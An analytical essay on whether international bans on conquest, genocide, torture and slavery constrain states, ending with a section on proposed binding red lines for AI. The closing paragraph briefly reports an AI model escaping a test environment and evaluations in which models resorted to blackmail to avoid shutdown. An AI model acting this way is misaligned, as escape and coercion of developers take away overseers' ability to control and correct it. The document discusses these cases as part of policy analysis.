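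The results also depend on whether the count includes seizures that other states later accepted. *International Responses to Territorial Conquest* (2009), from the JCPA, an Israeli research centre, reports preliminary results on close to 20 completed conquests since the UN Charter. The Security Council or the General Assembly formally condemned fewer than a third of them, and open acceptance was about as common as condemnation. Excluding the accepted cases would make the norm look stronger than it is, because most of the remaining cases would be ones that other states had opposed.

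Five well-known cases show how much the definitions matter:

| Case | Did the attacker take territory? | Did a state lose its independence? | Did a main UN body reject the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India in Goa, 1961 | Yes | No | No |
| North Vietnam in South Vietnam, 1975 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iraq in Kuwait, 1990 | Yes, for seven months | Yes, for seven months | Yes |
| United States in Iraq, 2003 | No | Yes, during the occupation | No |
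| Russia in Crimea, 2014 | Yes | No | Yes |

A study of state death would include Iraq in 2003 but leave out Crimea. A study of conquered territory would do the opposite.

### Did the norm cause the decline?

Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, attributes the drop after the Second World War mainly to the norm. The best evidence is that governments kept overthrowing other governments but mostly stopped taking their land. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, but the United States left both countries' borders in place. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 and installed a new government without annexing the country.

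The cost of occupation alone does not easily explain why annexations have become rarer than occupations. Nationalist resistance made foreign rule very expensive in Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and probably discouraged conquest. But if cost were the whole explanation, occupations should have become just as rare. Annexation may still cost more than supporting a friendly government, since the conqueror has to rule the new population permanently.

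Altman's evidence suggests that the norm does not explain the decline in conquest. A ban on conquest covers an empty island as well as a province, so if the ban explained the decline, small seizures should have declined too. Seizures of places with few people and no garrison did not. Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to start a war, not changes to borders as such, and that conquest declined because war did. A defender of the norm could reply that other states react only to large breaches. The law itself imposes its special duties only for serious ones. The defender could then still claim that the norm restrains large conquests, but would have to concede that it restrains small ones only weakly.

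Nuclear weapons explain part of the peace in Europe, where each alliance feared a war with the other. They cannot explain stable borders in Africa or Latin America, where no state had a nuclear bomb for most of this period. They also do not always protect their owners' territory. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain, which ruled them, had nuclear weapons, and Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil a year after India tested its own. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. Fear of escalation has limited what other states will do against Russia.

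Economic change better explains the decline of large conquests. States that get most of their income from land have more to gain by taking it, and there are fewer such states than there used to be. PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, summarises a study covering 200 years in which dependence on land predicted competition over territory. The result held across 160 statistical models and in both democracies and autocracies. But modern economies can still be valuable to a conqueror. The political scientist Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial countries it occupied.

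American power may matter most. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* credits American security commitments with upholding the ban. But in 1962, according to Methfessel (2025) in *Territorial Conflicts on the World Stage*, the United States pressed the Netherlands to hand over West Papua to Indonesia, which had threatened to take the territory by force. Indonesia later staged a vote among delegates it had handpicked and intimidated, and most of the General Assembly accepted the result. Explaining the record by American power is partly compatible with explaining it by the norm itself, because a norm without a central enforcer needs strong states willing to defend it.

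Decolonisation created dozens of weak states with disputed borders. These conditions favoured conquest, but the new governments had a strong common interest in leaving the borders alone. A government that took its neighbour's land on ethnic grounds would have invited similar claims against itself. In 1964 the members of the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the borders they had inherited. As Methfessel shows, most African governments also opposed the secession of Katanga from the Congo and of Biafra from Nigeria. They were less strict about land still under colonial rule, and African and Asian governments mostly supported India when it took Goa from Portugal.

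The surprising stability of borders in Africa and Asia during the Cold War, when the Security Council was mostly unable to act, is probably the best evidence that a territorial norm can hold without a world government. The norm matched what the new governments already wanted, but it also gave them a simple rule to coordinate on. None of the rival causes accounts for the whole decline in conquest. Economic change and the end of empire probably explain much of the fall in the area conquered, while the norm is most useful for explaining why victorious armies so often left borders unchanged.

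### How to isolate the norm's effect

A better test would include only pairs of states with a live territorial dispute. Some of these pairs promised by treaty not to take land by force, and they did so at different times. Researchers could measure how the number and size of conquest attempts changed after each promise, and compare that with the change over the same period among similar pairs that had not yet made one. A worldwide change, such as the spread of trade, would affect both groups. The comparison would also have to account for alliances, nuclear weapons and military strength.

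It is hard to tell whether treaties against aggression restrain states, mainly because governments that already plan to keep the peace are more likely to sign them. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying promises that states made for other reasons, such as to meet a regional organisation's membership requirements. They could also check whether annexation fell more than occupation did, which we would expect if the norm had an effect but not if states had only become more averse to war in general.

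Even this design could measure only the effect of a treaty commitment, because the customary ban now applies to every state and there are none without it to compare. The estimates would also be rough, since there were only 175 attempts in 107 years.

### From Kuwait to Ukraine

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it first said it was helping a revolutionary government that had invited it. Within a week it announced a "merger", and it later declared Kuwait an Iraqi province on historical grounds. Almost no government believed either story, and no other attempt to annex an entire UN member has failed so clearly. But Kuwait's oil gave powerful states an unusually strong reason to expel Iraq. They had no such reason to expel Indonesia from East Timor, which it invaded in 1975. The Security Council called on Indonesia to withdraw, but nobody forced it to, and it stayed until 1999.

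In 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea almost without a fight. President Vladimir Putin at first denied that they were Russian. Russia then argued that local officials had invited it in and that Crimeans had chosen to join Russia in a referendum. It cited the precedent of Kosovo, which had declared independence from Serbia in 2008 after NATO's intervention. Most governments that voted at the UN rejected Russia's argument, and several imposed sanctions.

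*False Consent and Unlawful Title* (Kamberi and Mehmeti, 2026) considers whether a referendum under foreign military control can give a state lawful title to territory. Such a referendum cannot do so without defeating the purpose of self-determination, because the army that organises the vote also controls who can campaign and who can safely vote no.

Crimea fits Altman's account of the fait accompli, although it was much larger than most targets of such seizures. The invasion of February 2022 does not fit, because Russia tried to control a whole country of about 40 million people. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier for that reason and warns that international recognition of Russia's gains could tempt others. By the end of 2025 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, an area nearly eight times the average conquerors took each year after 1948.

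Putin claimed self-defence and said that Russia was protecting Donetsk and Luhansk, whose independence it had recognised three days earlier. He had also written that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia, which comes close to denying that there was a separate state to invade. In the best-known reply at the Security Council, Kenya's ambassador said that African states had accepted the borders they inherited because redrawing them along ethnic lines would have meant endless war.

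The reaction was much stronger than in 2014, but in *The Prohibition of Annexations and the Foundations of Modern International Law*, Brunk and Hakimi (2024) point out that nearly all the countries arming Ukraine were close American allies. China, usually a firm defender of territorial integrity, refused to condemn Russia and strengthened its ties with it. Brunk and Hakimi think many governments still support the ban on annexation but now see its defence as part of a contest over American dominance. They conclude that the war has weakened the ban. The overwhelming UN vote against the annexations shows that Russia has not persuaded other states to change the rule. The vote gives less assurance that they would defend it against a stronger country than Russia or on behalf of a victim with fewer allies.

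### Uses of force in 2025 and 2026

Most major American uses of force in these two years did not aim to take territory. On 22 June 2025 American bombers struck three nuclear sites in Iran, nine days after Israel began its own attacks. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel against the threat of an Iranian nuclear weapon. Many lawyers rejected this, because self-defence traditionally requires an actual or imminent attack. Russia and China condemned the strikes, while many American allies avoided saying whether they were lawful.

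On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger bombing campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They again claimed self-defence. In March the Security Council condemned Iran's retaliatory attacks on Gulf states but not the bombing campaign.

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. American officials called this a law enforcement operation. International law gives no state a general right to arrest people in another country without its consent, let alone to bomb that country to do so. Brazil, Mexico, Russia and China condemned the operation, but several European governments were more cautious and stressed that Maduro had lacked legitimacy.

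China has threatened force against Taiwan. Its most recent large-scale threat was a set of live-fire exercises around the island in December 2025. It says that Taiwan is part of China, so the matter is internal and the ban on force between states does not apply. The United States and several of its allies criticised the exercises. Brunk and Hakimi add that China uses pressure that may fall short of force to strengthen its hold on disputed features in the South China Sea.

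These cases suggest that the ban on conquest is holding up better than the wider ban on force. Neither Iran nor Venezuela lost any territory. But powerful states justified force with broad or implausible claims, and most of their allies did not challenge them.

### The pressure on Greenland

Greenland, an autonomous territory of about 56,000 people within the Kingdom of Denmark, is a more direct test of the ban on conquest. In 2025 President Donald Trump repeatedly refused to rule out military force to acquire it. He argued mainly that the United States needed the island for its security, although a 1951 agreement already gave American forces extensive access. He offered no legal basis for taking it by force. The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, but lawyers disagree about how explicit a threat has to be.

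A voluntary transfer of Greenland would not breach the ban. But under a 2009 Danish law, Greenland's people decide on their own independence, and in a January 2025 poll 85 per cent opposed joining the United States. According to Adl and Williams, Denmark responded to the pressure in 2025 by committing a further 42 billion kroner (about $6 billion) to defence in the Arctic and North Atlantic.

In January 2026 several European countries sent small military contingents to Greenland. Trump then threatened tariffs on eight European countries unless they accepted an American purchase of the island. On 21 January he said he would not use force, and he withdrew the tariff threat after announcing the outline of a deal with NATO's secretary general. It is hard to know what changed his mind. European governments had united against him, stock markets had fallen, and some members of his own party in Congress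 had objected. The norm may have contributed by making it easier for these governments and members of Congress to agree that the demand was unacceptable. But Denmark also had rich and well-armed allies, which most potential victims of conquest lack.

### Do excuses keep a norm alive?

Almost every government in these cases claimed to be obeying the law. The International Court of Justice ruled on one such claim in 1986. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and armed rebels there, and said it was helping to defend El Salvador. The Court rejected that defence, but reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it appeals to an exception within it, even if the exception does not apply.

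The reasoning makes sense as a way to identify law. If Russia believed that states were free to invade their neighbours, it would not have needed to claim self-defence. Other governments can also check an excuse. They could see that Kuwait's supposed revolutionary government had no real support, and that Ukraine had not attacked Russia.

A government's excuse for breaking a norm is weak evidence that the norm restrains anyone. Japan claimed that local people had chosen independence when it created a puppet state in Manchuria in 1932, and Germany staged a fake Polish attack before invading Poland in 1939. The ban on aggressive war was failing badly at the time, so governments evidently offer excuses even when a norm is losing its force. Excuses can also widen a rule's exceptions over time, because each time a government quietly accepts a strained claim of self-defence, the next such claim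 becomes easier to defend.

It is more informative to look at how other states respond and whether states avoid actions they cannot excuse. The ban on annexation does better than the ban on force on both measures. Few governments accepted Russia's reasons for annexing Ukrainian land, while many tolerated American reasons for bombing Iran. Governments have also found it easier to invent a self-defence claim for an air strike than for permanently taking another state's territory.

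Some leaders no longer claim to be following the accepted rule. In 2019, after the United States recognised the Golan Heights as Israeli, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that a country which starts a war of aggression and loses land cannot claim it back. He was arguing for a different rule, under which a state may keep land it takes in self-defence. The usual explanation of the ban on annexation leaves some room for such a rule. The Atlantic Council's *All West Bank annexation proposals are illegal*, for example, derives the ban from the Charter's ban on force, which has an exception for self-defence. Brunk and Hakimi argue that the ban on annexation is separate and applies even when the original use of force was lawful. A 1970 General Assembly declaration supports their view, since it rejects any acquisition of territory by force. Brunk and Hakimi also criticise the International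 Law Commission for leaving the ban off its 2022 list of peremptory norms.

Trump went further in January 2026, when he told *The New York Times* that he did not need international law. He also said that his government should follow it, but that this depended on how one defined it. By the Court's reasoning, this attitude is more dangerous to the norm than a bad excuse, because a leader who makes an excuse still acknowledges a rule that others can hold him to.

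## The record on genocide, torture and slavery

Compliance with the norms that protect people inside states is much harder to measure than compliance with the ban on conquest, because governments usually torture people in places outsiders cannot enter. As law, the bans on genocide, torture and slavery have survived almost intact, and no government openly claims a right to do any of the three. It is less clear how much they have changed what governments do.

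### Do countries that join the treaties behave better?

Most research compares countries that have joined a human rights treaty with countries that have not. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Hathaway assembled data on 166 countries from 1960 to 1999, covering genocide, torture and three other areas. The genocide data came from a database that scores each country each year by the number of deaths, from 0 for fewer than 300 to 5 for 256,000 or more. The database includes the mass killing of political opponents, which the Genocide Convention does not cover. For torture, Hathaway and a research assistant read the US State Department's annual human rights reports for 1985 to 1998 and scored each country from 1 (little or none) to 5 (widespread or routine).

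Average scores differed little between members and non-members. Members of the 1984 Convention against Torture scored 2.70 and non-members 2.76, while members of the Genocide Convention scored 0.074 and non-members 0.093. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had joined the Genocide Convention, as had 47 per cent of those with the worst killing. The gap was much wider for an optional clause of the torture convention that lets other states complain about a member's conduct. Countries that had accepted the clause averaged 2.06, against 2.85 for the rest. But a government that tortures little has little to fear from accepting the clause, so the gap does not show that the clause reduced torture.

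Hathaway then controlled for war, wealth, democracy, population and the previous year's score. Neither treaty had a reliable link to better practice, and in some versions of the analysis members did worse than expected. These negative results depended on the method. The genocide result was statistically significant only when Hathaway allowed for fixed differences between countries, and the torture result only when she did not. Hathaway suggested that joining a treaty may relieve pressure on a government, which earns credit for its commitment while nobody checks closely what it does next. She also warned that the negative results might arise because abusive governments are more likely to join, or because monitors learn more about abuses in member countries.

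Breaches of the torture convention were common. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, calculated that in an average year between 1987 and 2004, 83 per cent of states violated it and 42 per cent did so systematically. Among democracies the figures were 77 and 30 per cent. Four in five states violated the convention in the year they ratified it.

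Later researchers tried to compare countries that were more alike. Daniel Hill's "Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior" (2010) matched countries that had ratified each of three UN treaties with similar countries that had not. Women's political rights improved among states that joined the convention on discrimination against women. Hill found no similar improvement among members of the torture convention or the general covenant on civil and political rights, and they may even have become more repressive.

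According to the summary in *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018), *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) linked seven of the thirteen agreements it studied to better practice, mostly in countries that had been neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies since the Second World War. Simmons argues that a treaty gives local activists a demand to organise around and local lawyers a claim to take to court. In a stable democracy they have less left to win, and in a stable autocracy they cannot organise safely or rely on the judges. This explanation is attractive because foreign governments rarely punish abuses that do not affect them, whereas a prisoner's relatives and lawyers have a direct interest in stopping them.

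All these studies measure what joining a treaty adds. They cannot measure the effect of the peremptory norm, because the bans on torture and genocide also bind countries that never joined.

### How better monitoring can hide improvement

A score based on human rights reports depends on how much abuse occurs and how much of it monitors find. Suppose a country's police torture 1,000 people a year, and monitors learn of one case in ten. Twenty years later the police torture 400 people a year, and monitors learn of one case in four. The reports record 100 cases in both years, even though torture has fallen by 60 per cent.

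*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argued that monitoring of human rights had become stricter worldwide. Amnesty International and the State Department, whose reports supply most of the data, had begun to look harder and in more places for abuse, and to classify more acts as abuse. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001, and researchers scored torture there as frequent in both years. Courts became stricter too. In a 1999 case against France, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment might count as torture in future.

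Fariss combined thirteen existing measures of repression, covering 1949 to 2010, in a model that treats each as an imperfect sign of a country's true level of abuse. Eight came from human rights reports, which their publishers do not revise when new facts emerge. The other five recorded genocides, massacres and political executions, which researchers do update. Fariss let the strictness of the eight report-based measures vary from year to year and used the five records of killings as a fixed baseline.

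Average repression hardly changed in the model with a constant standard, but when the standard could change, respect for people's physical safety improved from the late 1970s onwards. The link between joining the torture convention and a government's conduct also switched from negative to positive, though the positive link was weak (p < 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05). *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) later reported a positive link for UN human rights treaties more broadly, which held across several ways of measuring abuse.

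The improving trend depends heavily on that baseline. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced every indicator of lesser abuses, including torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got the same trend. When they allowed all the indicators to have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied that they had offered little evidence that human rights were not improving or that the standard was not changing. Their test still undermines any claim about torture based on this trend, because it suggests that the trend comes almost entirely from mass killing, which is rarer and more extreme and can decline while torture continues.

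Newer work supports Fariss on the reports. In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023) used language-processing software to look for changes over time, and ran an experiment on the people who score the reports. They found bias in the monitoring and reporting but none in the scoring. There has therefore probably been some progress on torture that the flat scores don't show, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

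Even if the progress is real, the treaties may have contributed little to it. Chilton and Posner note that Fariss's scores began improving in the 1970s, before the torture convention existed. They tested three treaties with five statistical methods and found no consistent effect. When they assigned ratifications to countries at random, the fictitious ratifications were linked to the scores about as strongly as the real ones. Ratifications and scores both rise over time, so they will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

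This is a strong objection to crediting ratification itself, but the norm against torture could still have mattered. Amnesty began its worldwide campaign against torture in 1972, and the UN General Assembly condemned torture in a declaration in 1975. Growing opposition to torture could have produced both the improvement and the treaty.

### Mass killing of civilians

Mass killing leaves more evidence than torture, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counts it every year. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook*, defines one-sided violence as the use of armed force by a government or an organised group against civilians that kills at least 25 of them in a year. This is much broader than genocide because it does not require intent to destroy a group. But the count leaves out people whom a government kills in custody, including those who die under torture. When sources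 conflict and none is clearly more reliable, the researchers generally use the lower figure.

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The 2024 figure was 14,200 (Rustad, 2026, *Conflict trends*), and the increase came from Sudan. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur, and massacres of civilians followed. The United States had accused the RSF of genocide that January.

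Even killing on this scale is hard to count. ACLED, another organisation that tracks political violence, recorded just over 4,200 civilians killed in RSF attacks in the first eleven months of 2025, which it said was probably a significant undercount. Uppsala's totals imply tens of thousands of deaths in Sudan.

The Uppsala series begins in 1989, four decades after states adopted the Genocide Convention, and its figures for 1994 and 2025 are far higher than for any other year. It therefore cannot show whether the ban has made genocide rarer. It does make Fariss's results less encouraging, since they end in 2010 and depend heavily on a decline in this kind of killing.

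Rustad reports that governments killed almost 5,900 of the civilians in the 2025 count, or about 8 per cent. The law on peremptory norms is less suited to the other 92 per cent of deaths, because its main duties fall on states. In Myanmar, the state's own soldiers did the killing, and the International Court of Justice could hold the state responsible. The law can do more against an armed group by restraining the governments that supply it. Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates in March 2025 for allegedly arming the RSF, which the Emirates denies. The Court dismissed the case two months later because the Emirates had opted out of the Court's jurisdiction over genocide disputes.

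### Slavery: from legal property to hidden crime

Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, but today no state recognises a right to own a person. Enforcement helped bring about this change, and for much of the nineteenth century it came mainly from Britain. After banning its own slave trade in 1807, Britain kept warships off West Africa for about sixty years, capturing some 1,600 ships and freeing about 150,000 people.

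In peacetime a British captain had no general right to stop a foreign ship. Britain therefore negotiated treaties that let each side search the other's merchant ships, and set up joint courts in ports such as Freetown and Havana to decide what happened to captured vessels. Under the early treaties a captain could usually seize a ship only if he found slaves aboard, so traders waited on the coast until the patrol had gone. Later treaties, including one with Spain in 1835, made the crime much easier to prove by also allowing captains to seize ships with no slaves aboard if they carried shackles, extra water casks or planks for a slave deck.

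The patrols still missed most of the trade. Slavers carried roughly three million Africans across the Atlantic after 1807, about twenty times the number the navy freed. The United States refused to allow searches until 1862, so many slavers flew the American flag. British pressure worked best in Brazil, where warships entered the harbours in 1850 and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil's parliament passed an effective ban within months, and the number of Africans brought in fell from tens of thousands a year to almost none by 1852.

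Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in "Explaining Costly International Moral Action" (1999), estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of its national income each year and a total of about 5,000 lives. They attribute the campaign mainly to the influence of religious reformers in British politics. The campaign is an exception to the rule that states leave enforcement to others, but it is a poor model for enforcement among equals. Britain had by far the strongest navy, violated other states' rights when it suited the campaign, and used the slave trade to justify bombarding Lagos in 1851, ten years before it annexed the city.

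Abolition on land took longer. It reached Britain's colonies in the 1830s, the United States in 1865, Brazil in 1888 and Saudi Arabia in 1962. Mauritania, the last country to abolish slavery, did so in 1981 but did not make owning slaves a crime until 2007.

Legal abolition mattered greatly because it ended the state's help for slave owners. In 1860 American law treated about four million people as property. Their owners could sell them, borrow against them and call on officials to return those who escaped. A trafficker today has to hide his victims from the police or bribe officers, and he cannot go to court to recover someone who runs away.

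Yet forced labour persists on a huge scale. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, nearly three million more than in 2016. Forced labour is a broader category than slavery, and private individuals and firms were responsible for most of it. Governments find very few of the victims. According to the US State Department, authorities worldwide identified about 134,000 victims of human trafficking in 2023. Trafficking and forced labour overlap but are not identical, though the gap is far too large to be explained by the difference in definitions.

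National law also has gaps. Katarina Schwarz and Jean Allain reported in 2020 that 94 countries, almost half of the UN's members, had no law making slavery a crime. None of them recognises slave ownership, but their prosecutors may have to charge a slave-holder with kidnapping or assault instead.

### Redefining torture after 2001

Abolition left slave-holders with no legal argument, but American officials who wanted to use harsh interrogation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could still argue that their methods were not torture. The Convention against Torture defines torture as the intentional infliction of "severe pain or suffering", by or with the consent of an official, for purposes such as extracting information, but it does not specify how much pain is severe.

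In August 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of organ failure or death to count as torture. It added that an interrogator was not guilty unless he specifically aimed to cause such pain. A second memo approved ten techniques for the CIA, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face to make him feel that he is drowning. The Justice Department had earlier prosecuted a Texas sheriff, in 1983, for using water torture on suspects, and he went to prison.

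The CIA held at least 119 people and used its "enhanced interrogation" techniques on at least 39 of them, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report. Interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times. Harsh methods also spread to military prisons. In 2008, the Senate Armed Services Committee found that senior officials bore major responsibility for abuses by American troops.

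President George W. Bush consistently denied that the United States tortured. His officials were reinterpreting the legal ban on torture, and Article 53 does little to prevent that kind of change.

Ryder McKeown argued in "Norm Regress" (2009) that the damage went well beyond the prisoners. Political scientists often describe norms as spreading from a few campaigners to many states until people take them for granted. McKeown thought the process could run backwards. By openly debating whether torture worked, American politicians and commentators were treating it as a policy option with benefits and drawbacks, and other governments could cite a leading democracy's example.

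American institutions later largely restored the ban on torture. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 definition of torture in June 2004, shortly after it leaked. Congress banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of detainees in 2005, though the CIA's programme continued in a reduced form. President Barack Obama ended the programme in January 2009, and Congress wrote his limits on interrogation into law in 2015, after the Senate voted for them by 78 to 21. "Breaking the Ban?" (2019), by Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink, found that American policy did not change global human rights trends but did affect countries that had helped with the CIA's programme, especially those with weak legal institutions.

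McKeown's forecast of a slow death therefore looks too pessimistic, though the recovery was incomplete, since the Justice Department charged no CIA officer over the interrogations. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". As president he said he believed torture worked, but he deferred to his defence secretary, who opposed it, and left the 2015 law in place. The legal limit held even though the president disagreed with it, partly because lawmakers had made it specific. The law confines interrogators to the methods in a published army manual, so less depends on how severe pain is defined.

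The redefinition depended on secrecy. The government relied on the 2002 memo for almost two years while nobody outside could challenge it. The memo became public only after photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared in April 2004, and it was withdrawn within weeks of becoming public.

### Does it matter to the public that torture is illegal?

If voters care about international law, a government that breaks it may lose support at home. In an American survey experiment, "International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture" (2013), Geoffrey Wallace told some respondents about international agreements against torture and varied how the agreements worked. Learning about the agreements reduced support for torture. The effect was largest when the rules were precise and when a third party enforced them. How strongly the agreement bound the government made little difference.

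Adam Chilton's 2014 experiment, also with American respondents, was about solitary confinement in prisons, which is not always torture. Telling respondents about human rights agreements raised support for reform modestly at most. Chilton and Mila Versteeg then asked about torture directly in "International Law, Constitutional Law, and Public Support for Torture" (2016). A bare majority of respondents who received no legal argument supported torture. Telling others that it violated international law or the US Constitution did not reduce support by a statistically significant amount.

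The experiments suggest a small effect at best. They probably overstate the law's effect in a real dispute, because survey respondents hear from an impartial source that torture is illegal, whereas in 2002 and afterwards the American public heard from its own government that its interrogation methods were lawful. The experiments also cannot measure slower effects, such as those on people who grow up in a country where torture has always been a crime.

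### Finding out what happens in a cell

Torturers can respond to better monitoring by changing their methods instead of stopping. In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali traced the history of methods that leave few marks, such as electric shocks, forced standing and the use of water. He argued that police in democracies often pioneered them because journalists, doctors and judges were watching. The CIA's list of approved methods fits this pattern. If Rejali is right, a fall in visible injuries may partly reflect a change of technique.

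*Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), led by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, studied sixteen countries over three decades. Torture fell most where the police in practice told families about an arrest, let detainees see a lawyer and a doctor promptly, and held nobody in secret. Prosecuting torturers and inspecting prisons also helped, but less. Passing the right laws achieved little when officers ignored them.

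These safeguards reduce the time a prisoner spends alone with interrogators and create witnesses. A 2002 protocol to the Convention against Torture applies the same idea internationally by letting UN experts and national inspectors visit any place of detention. About half the world's states have joined it, but China, Russia and the United States have not.

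## Proposals for binding prohibitions on AI, measured against the existing norms

Scientists, campaigners and UN officials have proposed absolute international bans on certain kinds of AI, usually called red lines. States have not made any of these bans binding worldwide. Existing peremptory norms forbid governments to commit genocide by any means, including with an AI system, but they do not forbid anyone to build a system that humans cannot control.

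### Who has proposed what

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on five limits for AI. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should it consistently mislead its designers about whether it could do these things. The scientists wanted to make access to global markets conditional on a country's rules meeting common standards.

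The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers do not endorse particular bans, but their examples include AI that can replicate itself without authorisation and AI that humans could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

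The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, made a similar appeal on 7 September 2026. He asked the countries that host or supply AI developers to agree on what the technology must never do, and wanted independent bodies to verify compliance (The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), though such a framework might contain no absolute ban. The next day he repeated an older and more specific request for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

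Some governments have also issued statements. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published on 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Nine countries and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers that signed promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that it set no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

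The United States and China have made narrower statements to each other. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Being "involved" could mean as little as an officer approving hundreds of targets a day, with a few seconds for each.

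None of these texts is legally binding, and the closest binding law is European. The EU's AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the bans cover what people do with AI, not how capable or controllable a system may be. The Council of Europe has also adopted a treaty on AI and human rights, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) observes that it does not specifically address the risk of human extinction.

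### Would a ban on uncontrollable AI pass the test?

One of the Global Call's examples is a ban on developing any AI system that humans could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. To become a peremptory norm, the ban would first have to be general international law. States as a whole would then have to accept that no agreement could set it aside.

The ban fails at the first step. No treaty contains it, so it would have to be customary law. As far as anyone knows, no government has deliberately built an uncontrollable AI, but this restraint counts as evidence of a customary ban only if governments believe the law requires it. They may not want such a system, or not know how to build one. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. No state had used one in war since 1945, but the Court would not infer a customary ban from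 this, because states disagreed deeply about whether they had held back out of legal obligation.

Official statements do not yet fill the gap. The September declaration uses the word "must", but its signatories also "call for" safety testing and ask UN members to "explore" creating an international institution. This is policy language, and no signatory said that building an uncontrollable system was already illegal. Support is also too narrow. Together, the September declaration and the Paris Call list 24 countries, about one in eight UN members, and none is in Latin America. The United States and China are on neither list. Neither can veto a new customary rule, but the International Court of Justice said in 1969 that the practice of specially affected states matters when a rule forms quickly. It would be hard to show a general practice on advanced AI without the two countries that lead its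 development.

There is even less evidence for the second step. A government could sincerely oppose uncontrollable AI and still think that states may make exceptions by treaty. The September declaration calls for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which suggests that governments would then negotiate what to do. Under a peremptory ban, they could negotiate only how to stop the project that crossed the threshold.

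Several kinds of evidence would change this assessment. The most useful early sign would be national laws that make it a crime to build such a system, especially in the United States and China. A General Assembly resolution could help if it described the ban as existing law and nearly all states voted for it and explained their votes in legal terms. Governments would also have to call breaches illegal, including breaches by allies. For the second step, they would have to say that even a treaty among all the leading AI powers could not permit such a system. A treaty that forbade reservations would be some evidence of this, but weaker than a direct statement.

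States would also need a clearer definition of control. Türk said that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. By that standard, companies have already built AI that is too powerful. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several developers have published evaluations in which models resorted to something like blackmail. Governments that adopted Türk's standard would have to condemn systems built by their own companies. The shutdown standard is easier to accept, but a developer might not know that its system violated the standard until an attempt to shut it down failed.

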